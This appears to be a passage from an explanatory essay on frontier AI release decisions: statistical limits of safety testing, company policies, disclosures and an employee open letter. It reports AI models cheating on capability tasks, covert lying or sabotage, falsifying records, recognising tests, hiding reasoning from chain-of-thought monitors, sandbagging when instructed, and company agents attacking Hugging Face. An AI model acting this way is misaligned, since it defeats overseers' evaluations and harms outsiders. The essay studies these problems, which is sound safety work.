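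Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises a more practical objection to the mirage argument. People usually care about the all-or-nothing result, since a program that is nearly right may not run at all. Researchers may also find the smooth measure only after a skill has suddenly improved and they know what to look for. This seems right. The mirage paper helps a developer who already knows which skill to watch and can award partial credit for it, but it offers little help with a skill that nobody thought of.

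Most of this debate is about forecasting a model's skills before training it. A company about to release a model can test the finished model directly, for example by giving it addition problems. For the skills the company has chosen to test, the harder problem at that stage is that it can run only a limited number of tests.

### What 3,000 clean runs prove

If a developer runs a model 3,000 times and sees no dangerous failure, the developer can rule out failure rates above roughly 0.1% at the usual 95% confidence level, but not lower rates. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 clean runs in a row is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. If people use the released model 100 million times a day, a rate of 0.1% means 100,000 failures a day.

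| Test runs without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. The calculation assumes that the test requests are a random sample of what users will ask, that the runs are independent, that graders catch every failure and that the model behaves the same in tests as in use. In practice, developers often pick unusually hard requests and switch off the finished product's filters, so ordinary use may be safer than the tests suggest. But attackers keep trying until something works and then share it with each other, so deliberate misuse may be more of a risk than the tests suggest.

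Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them Anthropic researchers, wrote in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that typical test sets contain hundreds to thousands of requests, while deployed models receive billions a day. A model that refuses a request once may comply on a later attempt, so they estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each request instead of recording a single pass or fail. The highest of these probabilities grew in a regular pattern as the number of requests rose, and the team extrapolated from it to forecast the worst cases in a much larger set.

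Using 900 requests, researchers forecast the risk in 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of misuse cases. This is an improvement on counting failures and finding none. But the forecasts are based on the ten riskiest requests in the sample, so an unlucky sample can make them misleading. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of requests after release as in the test and, in the misuse experiments, that attackers don't adapt. In one set of experiments, it underestimated the worst risk 34% of the time. An error of a factor of ten is tolerable when a company is deciding how many moderators to hire, but much less so when a single failure could be catastrophic.

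### Tasks that no longer measure the model

Counting failures also requires a test that still works on the model. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, rates models by a 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350. That range, though wide, was narrow enough to support the conclusion that the model was a low-risk step beyond its predecessor.

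The same approach failed in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had run on that set-up, either by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbade. The estimate therefore depended on how METR treated the cheating.

| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
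| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None stated |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the long tasks, which are the informative ones for a model this capable. The highest value is far beyond the task lengths at which METR trusts its measurements. METR considered none of the three numbers robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compared them to bathroom scales that show 130 pounds for a barefoot person and over 3,000 for the same person in boots.

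METR nevertheless concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors in software and research, and that it didn't reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. METR based this on other test scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be correct, but it is an extrapolation of the sort that failed for three-digit addition, and OpenAI itself supplied the test scores. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to treat the arrangement as robust oversight.

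METR found the model's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it was easy to see. It reasoned that if OpenAI's staff could catch cheating and attempts to conceal it, they would probably catch something worse. METR would worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says that tests before deployment can't show whether such a model has improved or has learned to hide its faults, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

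### Models that recognise a test

The evidence that models can tell when they are being tested comes mainly from joint work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI. Their paper *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports an attempt to reduce covert actions, such as lying or secretly sabotaging a task. After OpenAI trained its model o3 to consult written rules against deception, covert actions fell from 13% of cases to 0.4% across 26 kinds of test.

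Part of that success may only reflect o3's awareness that it was being tested. The share of samples in which o3 wrote in its chain of thought that it was being evaluated rose from 2.3% before the training to 4.5% after. Further experiments showed that this kind of reasoning made o3 less likely to act covertly. At face value, it was too rare to explain most of the drop, since it rose by about 2 percentage points while covert actions fell by more than 12. Awareness that o3 didn't write down could explain more, but nobody has measured it.

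In the same project, Apollo Research compared an early and a late version of a model from one of OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs. The run aimed only to make the model more capable and included no safety training. The early version said it was being evaluated in 2.0% of samples, and the late version in 20.6%. So a model can start recognising safety tests without being trained on them.

Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya followed this up in March 2026 with *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, on OpenAI's alignment research blog. The run turned out to be part of o3's own training, and newer runs showed the same tendency. The two researchers studied a broader habit they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. The habit increased even in tests where the model's reasoning got no longer, so longer reasoning doesn't explain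 the increase. They suspect that thinking about the grader helps a model earn reward, in which case more training of this kind will tend to produce more metagaming.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave well. In one test, a model answered a survey privately and then had to give a safety board a copy, which it could falsify. It reasoned increasingly about oversight as the run went on, but its rate of misbehaviour stayed high, with no clear change overall. Apollo Research reports that models often guess the purpose of a test wrongly, and it found no sign that they pursue long-term goals of their own. In real use, reviewers confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT responses.

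Results from another test, which gave the model a chance to falsify records, are also hard to interpret. Between the end of the capability run and o3's release, misbehaviour in this test fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Either the later training made the model honest, or the model stopped writing down what it had worked out about the test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still looking for a way to tell which had happened.

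This undermines the sampling calculation, and more runs don't help. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, 300 million clean runs are no better evidence of how it behaves elsewhere than 3,000.

### Losing sight of the reasoning

Researchers could count evaluation awareness only because the models wrote it down. In 2025, Jakub Pachocki and several OpenAI colleagues signed a paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, Gizmodo reports. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", according to the system card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

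According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol had, and is less likely to include incriminating information. The trade publication Forkast reports that a score for this control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. When OpenAI's testers instructed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations and complete some sabotage tasks without being detected.

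These results show what Astra can do when instructed, and OpenAI has evidence that it is less inclined to misbehave. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI also found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. But the monitors check the model's chain of thought as well as its actions, and a drop in flags is less reassuring when the model has become better at keeping things out of that chain of thought. OpenAI seems to have recognised this problem. Six days after the launch, it added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

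Some safety experts were less worried about Astra than about what would follow it. Fortune (2026) reports that they objected to its use of looped transformers, a design that passes information repeatedly through the same parts of the network, so that more of the work can happen without written reasoning. They feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Pachocki that others might take it further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. As with testing time in the two-company example, a company that gives up some performance to keep its model's reasoning readable adds little to the world's safety if its rivals don't do the same.

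Testing is still useful because a failed test is much stronger evidence than a passed one. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in internal tests.

### The case for learning from release

If tests can't reveal everything, a company might do better to release models in stages and learn from each one. Developers call this iterative deployment, and OpenAI has practised versions of it since its staged release of GPT-2 in 2019. Google DeepMind's safety paper calls deployment one of the best strategies for finding new capabilities, because people discover what a model is useful for by using it. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players found that they could get it to discuss any subject with the right inputs.

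Sampling arithmetic supports gradual release. Suppose the developer first opens the model to a group that makes a million requests a day. After 30 days without a failure, it has 30 million clean runs, enough to rule out failure rates above about 1 in 10 million. A full release at 100 million uses a day would then produce at most about 10 failures a day, compared with a limit of 100,000 based on the 3,000 laboratory runs. These requests are also real, so a model is less likely to treat them as a test. Gradual release also lets schools, banks and security teams adjust to a weaker system before a stronger one arrives, which is the point of Altman and Pachocki's comparison with the car.

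The drawback is that the public discovers the failures by experiencing them. If the true rate in this example were 1 in 1,000, the first group would encounter about 1,000 failures on the first day. That may be an acceptable way to learn about rude answers or faulty code, as long as users report the problem and the developer can correct it, but even then it doesn't justify skipping inexpensive tests. Ganguli and colleagues cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that produced hateful language after the company released it without proper scrutiny.

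The argument for staged release fails for harms that nobody can undo. Someone who uses a model to help make a pathogen won't report it, and the first sign may come months later. Withdrawing the model then doesn't take back the instructions. A cautious first stage may also miss the danger, because a developer that starts with trusted customers learns little about how attackers would behave.

Cyberattacks fall in between. Defenders can repair a flaw once they know about it, so giving them a model early can reduce the damage attackers later do with it. This works if the defenders finish first, and a developer hurrying to the next stage gives them less time.

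OpenAI has also used the step-by-step method internally. It limited access to Astra at first even among its own staff, then widened it. OpenAI says this experience shaped the safeguards for the public launch, including a new system for monitoring misbehaviour. A company can therefore learn a good deal from internal use before release. But internal use can also harm outsiders when containment fails, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in any experiment.

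Gradual release also depends on each model being only a little more capable than the last, so the old dispute about emergence matters here again. Experience with this year's model is a fair guide to next year's if dangerous skills grow smoothly, but if some appear abruptly, society may have prepared for the wrong dangers. Google DeepMind's paper expresses doubt that the mirage argument is enough to justify assuming smooth progress. Small steps are also of little use if they come too quickly for anyone to learn from the last one, so a company that releases early in order to learn has a reason to wait before it releases again.

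OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against the worst dangers to be in place before a model is released, so someone must judge from tests alone, without evidence from public use, whether the model needs them.

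## What the companies' own documents say

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published when the model launched in March 2023, has a short passage headed "Acceleration". In it, the company said it was concerned about "racing dynamics leading to a decline in safety standards", about bad norms spreading and about advanced AI arriving sooner. OpenAI feared that launching GPT-4 would make its rivals hurry.

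OpenAI gave the risk of accelerating AI development as one reason it spent six months on safety research and testing before launching GPT-4. It also recruited forecasters, chosen for their record in forecasting competitions, and asked them how changing the launch date, the publicity or the way of selling the model would affect measurable signs of acceleration. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, and that a quieter launch than GPT-3's would too. OpenAI launched without the extra delay. In the GPT-4 system card, it didn't explain why or say how large an effect the forecasters expected, so readers can't judge how much the delay would have helped. It did warn that its forecasting method was experimental, and that quiet publicity has a limited effect when people can easily try something new.

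The forecast concerned the speed of the whole field and did not address whether GPT-4 itself was safe. OpenAI had asked the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, to examine one part of that question by testing whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. The early versions could not, but ARC never had the final version, which OpenAI had improved in ways that mattered for such tasks. ARC also could not train the model further to see what more it might do. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own further training "before a reliable judgement" was possible. The early results were some reassurance, but by OpenAI's own account the outside test for this danger was unfinished when the model was released.

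In a footnote, OpenAI repeated its Charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

### OpenAI's rule for a careless rival

The Charter promise covers a careful rival, but OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework also lets the company relax its safeguards if a careless rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Among other conditions, OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI reasoned that a careless rival raises the danger for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it.

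That is a fair argument about misuse. If one company's model will help anyone plan a cyberattack, a refusal from OpenAI mostly sends the attacker to that model. But it is a poor argument about loss of control, because an agent that escapes from OpenAI's computers does its damage whether or not a rival's agent could have done the same. OpenAI did not distinguish between these two risks in the clause.

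The condition about staying more protective prevents companies from endlessly weakening their safeguards in response to each other. Suppose company A's safeguards rate 10 on some scale and company B's rate 8, and both companies follow OpenAI's rule. A may lower its safeguards to just above 8. B then can't lower its own, because A's are still stronger. The decline stops just above the level of the least careful developer, so the condition offers little protection if that developer has almost no safeguards.

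Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, which says "we may adjust our requirements", including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks. The quotation sounds looser alone than in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, where the next sentence gives the conditions. A less conspicuous passage of the framework deserves more of the criticism. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. The framework doesn't separately require OpenAI to announce this, so outsiders would learn that the risk from a rival's models had affected a release only if OpenAI mentioned it among its published reasons.

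OpenAI also said in the framework that it could improve and release models more often than ever, so it needed automated tests that could keep up. To an employee who thinks releases come too fast, this looks like fitting the tests to the schedule. OpenAI could reply that running slow tests on every small update would take experts away from the models that most need their attention.

### Anthropic drops the promise to pause

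Anthropic's safety policy had an exception for careless rivals before OpenAI's did, but few people noticed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the website of the research organisation GovAI, traces its history. Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public promise that it would neither train nor release models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would stop, alone if necessary. The first version, from 2023, made an exception only for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor rushing towards a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, extended the exception to any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case Anthropic might lower its own safeguards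 and would press the US government to act.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept its existing protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons. It had previously committed to security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing future models, but version 3.0 makes this a recommendation for the industry instead.

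Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, mainly those involving "highly capable" models. For now, it defines these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no rival will soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
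| There is strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument | To delay until it matches their precautions |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| Rivals are close behind or ahead, and some can't show that their models are safe | No promise to delay |

The last row describes the race that employees worry about. Anthropic may carry on in that situation, but if its reason is that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report that justifies the decision. This approval power gives the Trust more influence than its power to request outside reviews does.

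A promise to be careful if everyone else is careful can also fail when every company means it, because each may wait for evidence that the others will be careful. The result would depend on whether the companies trust each other, as it does in the version of the two-company example where releasing alone has a payoff of 7.

Anthropic's main reason for the change followed the logic of the prisoner's dilemma. If a careful company stopped while others continued, it argued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic admitted in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", but it gave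 up the promise because it expected to need the freedom later.

Williams and Freund report another reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Earlier in February, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold for automating entry-level AI research, though it admitted that this was difficult to determine. Version 3.0 then removed that threshold and kept only the much higher one for highly capable models. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic removed the threshold to avoid reaching it, and the company had published a sabotage report on Opus 4.6 anyway. But with the threshold gone, an employee who had doubted the Opus 4.6 decision would have had less basis for challenging it.

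Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member defended the new approach as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows he will want to steer towards the Sirens when he hears them sing. Similarly, a promise to pause matters most when pausing would put a company at a competitive disadvantage, so dropping it for fear of competition gives up most of its value.

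Williams and Freund accept part of this criticism. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since admitting high risk in a report will cause less outcry than openly breaking a promise to stop. They also fear that other companies will weaken their rules without copying Anthropic's new risk reports. Anthropic must publish these every three to six months, and they also cover some models it uses only internally. Still, Williams and Freund ended up more favourable than they began, because they had never thought a pause likely and they prefer an honest account of what a company will do to a promise it won't keep.

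In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and he asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. Given the earlier exception, "broke" is too strong as a reading of the text. The charge is easier to defend as a complaint about what Anthropic let people believe, and Williams and Freund agree that the company failed to correct the impression that its promise was binding.

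By 8 July Anthropic had revised the policy four more times and kept an appendix on competitors. When Jacob Coxon resigned in September, the company cited the policy in its defence. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* described the policy as setting out when to slow development, but version 3.0 did not commit Anthropic to slowing down whenever the danger grew too great.

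### "An Alien Mind"

Three days after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published *An Alien Mind*, an essay on the company's website about how little anyone understands such systems. Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

He writes that large training runs are experiments and that their results sometimes surprise OpenAI. The more human abilities a model surpasses, the harder it becomes to say exactly how capable it is.

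Pachocki then describes two ways of training a model to behave well, and why he doesn't fully trust either. Developers can reward good conduct while the model learns to complete tasks. This usually works but may fail in situations the training didn't cover. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they followed a rule against deceiving people to gain access but broke the spirit of other rules they had learned elsewhere. Alternatively, developers can build on examples of good behaviour in the text the model first learned from. But if they train it hard enough on very difficult goals, it can learn to adapt its well-meaning reasoning to fit whatever achieves them. Since there is no good theory of how a model will behave in new situations, Pachocki thinks checking its behaviour may matter even more than the training methods. OpenAI's main check is to read the chain of thought, which he says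 is becoming less reliable.

The best argument Pachocki sees for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them to defend against other AI, for example by securing computer networks. He adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself because he believes there is no other way to stay at the frontier, but he stresses that he isn't saying researchers should collectively speed up AI research greatly. He wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce safety requirements that apply widely, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common in the meantime.

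The essay is strong evidence of unease at the top of OpenAI, since a chief scientist gains little by telling customers that his company hasn't solved the problem. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI released Astra too soon, because Pachocki writes about the pace of training and praises Astra as much better aligned than the model before it. Strong evidence of safety from its rivals would oblige Anthropic to wait until it matched them. But if Pachocki is right about every lab, no rival could provide that evidence.

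Pachocki also describes a night in mid-2023, after OpenAI researchers got the first results that made them confident they could scale up the training of reasoning models. He and a colleague spent it at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than people in their lifetime, and "wondering how to alert people". OpenAI had published its general worry about racing a few months earlier, but outsiders didn't know that this particular method worked, which was both alarming and a valuable trade secret. They could begin to judge the method in 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model.

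### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first publish a prospectus, filed as an S-1, that lists the serious risks it faces. Anthropic filed confidentially in June 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reported that by late September a draft was circulating among investors and Reuters had seen it. The public version followed on 26 October. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic warned, alongside the usual business risks, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

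Anthropic gave about 80 of the draft's 261 main pages to risks and 48 to its business, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. SpaceX, which owns xAI and listed its shares in June, gave about 38 of 277 pages to risks.

Anthropic's admissions about testing bear more directly on its release decisions than the sentence about humanity that made the headlines. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and can't guarantee that it will correctly identify the abilities it ought to restrict. It called its models' possible awareness of being tested "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It also warned that new abilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s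 Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. According to CBS News' summary of the filing, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, new models could arrive too fast for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them if AI comes to build its own successors. Employees who say that nobody understands a model when it ships are making much the same complaint.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve itself, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Yet AI that improves itself might also leave too little time for testing. Anthropic told investors that safety research is expensive, has unclear returns and must share limited funds with computing power and hiring. In September it had said that safety took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research during a sample week in July.

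Investors can't tell from these disclosures how likely a disaster is. Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. They have good reason to, because a shareholder who loses money may sue over a danger the company left out. The warning about humanity describes something that could happen, so it shows only that Anthropic and its lawyers thought the possibility worth listing. The statement about tests is more informative because it describes a weakness that Anthropic's current methods may already have.

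### Promise and warning side by side

In these four cases, the companies made confident statements about their products and issued warnings at around the same time, though sometimes to different audiences. If the companies had promised one thing in public and believed another, the statements and warnings should have been far apart in time or audience.

| Date | On the product or its promise | On the danger | Who could read the warning |
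|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI expected GPT-4 to speed up the development of new applications | OpenAI feared that releasing such models would set off a race and lower safety standards | Everyone, in the same system card |
| 6 September 2026 | Pachocki called Astra "significantly better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol | Pachocki said no lab could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer | Everyone, in the same essay |
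| September 2026 | Anthropic claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", City AM reported | Anthropic said models' possible awareness of tests limited its ability to judge their safety | Investors, then the public through the press in late September |
| September and October 2026 | Anthropic argued that AI could reshape the economy more than electricity did, according to Hindustan Times | Anthropic said advanced AI could pose existential risks to humanity | Investors, then the public in the same way, with the full filing on 26 October |

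OpenAI and Pachocki published the promise and the warning together. Anthropic's investors saw its warnings before its customers did, but the delay was short and partly due to securities rules. So the companies disclosed the general danger, and the difference is mostly in emphasis. A customer can easily hear about a new product without opening a system card or a prospectus's risk section.

These examples all come from papers that the companies chose or were required to publish. They wouldn't include a doubt that someone raised only in a meeting, such as a tester's opinion that a particular launch needed another month. Pachocki's night at the office became public only because he wrote about it three years later.

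### Are the warnings advertising?

Sceptics say this candour serves the companies, because calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. The State of AI, a little-known news site, argues that for five years existential risk was "unusually cheap" for Anthropic to discuss, because the subject set it apart from OpenAI as the responsible choice. That reputation also attracts staff, including Coxon, who joined the company because of it. Warnings may also encourage governments to write rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

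The State of AI itself says the prospectus is different, because a company is legally liable for what it tells potential shareholders there. That reply is only partly convincing, since a company can also limit its liability by listing every danger its lawyers can think of. Investors' reactions are better evidence. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that misbehaving models raise doubts about whether the companies can keep growing, and that small investors had every reason to question the companies' path. If danger sold shares, Anthropic should have emphasized it while trying to raise as much as $100 billion. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic instead mentioned existential risk briefly and in the passive voice, played down the danger and tried to sound like a normal company. It may have had a different message for investors than for recruits and journalists, but that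 would still mean it didn't expect fear to win investors over.

A company that warns its AI may transform the world makes its product sound powerful, even if the transformation would be terrible. It is harder to see what OpenAI gained by disclosing that ARC hadn't tested the final GPT-4, or what Anthropic gains by telling customers that it may find out what a model can do only after they have started using it.

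Pachocki's proposed safety requirements would bind OpenAI as well as its rivals. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that outside bodies should decide which developers have to prove their safety, and should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. A company that wanted rules only to keep out newcomers would be unlikely to ask for that, though large companies might still find the costs of complying easier to bear.

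A self-interested warning can still be true, and outsiders can check some of these. Apollo Research, working with OpenAI, measured test awareness in OpenAI's models a year before Anthropic told investors about the problem. No comparable measurement supports the warning of human extinction, so readers have to judge it by the arguments and by how much they trust the people making them.

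## How many employees share the worry

Pachocki's essay and Anthropic's prospectus show what a few senior people were willing to publish, but thousands of others work below them. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, more than a thousand people from rival companies signed the same open letter. It was the largest collective expression of worry among those employees.

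### One request and 1,324 signatures

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is only a few sentences long. Its signers think AI could make the future dramatically better, but see no guarantee that it will. They note that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. They say nobody can predict how much that would speed up progress, and that capabilities might grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Society may therefore need the option to slow development while it deals with new risks, improves security and strengthens oversight. No company or country wants to slow down alone, and the tools for a coordinated slowdown don't exist yet. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

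The letter's signers don't ask for a pause or object to the release of any model. They mention releases only once, in a passing reference to existing work on monitoring them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the many signers he had spoken to did not want a pause. Elsewhere he said the letter read almost like a call for help from people under competitive pressure to release products faster than they could control. Many signers may feel that way, but the letter is about the speed of AI research, so it would be a mistake to count their signatures as complaints about early releases.

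Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), 1,293 by the morning of 30 July (Notebookcheck, *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). So the list grew by only 17% after the first day. Bloomberg had reported that the letter was circulating before it came out, and the organisers had probably collected most of the signatures by then.

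Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) described the people on the list as "verified signatories". Outsiders can compare the names and job titles of those who gave their names with public profiles. But 267 of the first 1,134 signers, or 24%, were anonymous, according to a copy of the list made by the GitHub user akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (2026). Readers have to trust the organisers about those people. The 867 "named" signers also include one OpenAI employee listed under his online pseudonym, Roon. He said he had signed with his real name and the organisers thought the pseudonym was cooler.

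The list includes some of the most senior people in the industry. Amodei signed with four other Anthropic co-founders, including Jared Kaplan, who had defended the company's decision to drop its promise to pause. At OpenAI, Pachocki and the chief research officer, Mark Chen, signed. So did Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, and Anca Dragan, Google's head of AI safety and alignment. By 30 July the list also included Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs Safe Superintelligence.

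Two employers, Anthropic and OpenAI, then endorsed the petition. Anthropic said it supported the petition and pointed to its own research on AI that improves itself. OpenAI said the world would need to slow the pace "at some point in the future" if AI development accelerated enough. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language. Meta declined to comment and Google had not yet responded, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026).

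### Signatures against headcount

A thousand signatures would be a much larger share of the staff at a small company than at a large one. On the evening of 28 July, the researcher Andrew Trask divided the number of signatures from each of three companies by the number of people who listed that company as their employer on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduced his figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

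| Company | Staff according to LinkedIn | Signatures | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| **OpenAI** | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| **Google DeepMind** | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |
| **All three** | 26,259 | 1,095 | 4.2% |

About one in ten people at Anthropic signed, one in thirty at OpenAI and one in fifty at Google DeepMind. These figures are rough because Trask counted signers by searching the page for each company's name, which could also pick up stray mentions. The copy by akrolsmir, from the same day, has slightly lower counts of 533, 330 and 191. Using those barely changes the shares. Anthropic's, for example, drops from 9.8% to 9.6%.

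The headcounts are less certain, because LinkedIn can include former employees who haven't updated their profiles and miss employees who never joined the site. If a fifth of the people who listed Anthropic didn't work there, its share would rise from 9.8% to 12.3%. The 199 Google signers came from the whole company, but the headcount covers only DeepMind. One signer, for example, worked on security for media companies at Google Cloud. The true share at DeepMind must therefore be lower than 1.9%, unless LinkedIn overstates DeepMind's size.

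Meta had 62 signatures on the first day. Dividing that number by Meta's total workforce would be misleading, since most of its staff work on social networks rather than frontier models. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing. Its staff may not be worried, but it's also possible that nobody asked them to sign or that they thought it unwise.

A company-wide share also mixes people who know a lot about a model with people who know very little. The signers include recruiters and salespeople as well as the leaders of alignment teams. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on well-known employees, and that far more than 4% of them signed. If he is right, the letter shows that concern is common among senior researchers, whose opinion of the technology deserves extra weight. It would be useful to know what share of each company's safety researchers signed, but no count of those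 researchers is available.

### What a signature is worth

Not every signer is worried, so 9.8% isn't necessarily the minimum share of worried people at Anthropic, even if some worried people didn't sign. In a comment on the site, Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he didn't believe the current pace of development was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down. Danny Sawyer of Google thought a deliberate slowdown could do more harm than good if people handled it badly, but he signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one.

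Suppose that s is the share of employees who signed, a is the share of signers who are seriously worried about the present pace, and b is the share of non-signers who are. Then

share of all employees who are worried = s × a + (1 − s) × b

The letter supplies only s. With Anthropic's 9.8%, different guesses about the other two numbers give very different answers.

| Signers who are worried | Non-signers who are worried | Worried share of all staff |
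|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 5% |
| 80% | 5% | 12% |
| 80% | 50% | 53% |

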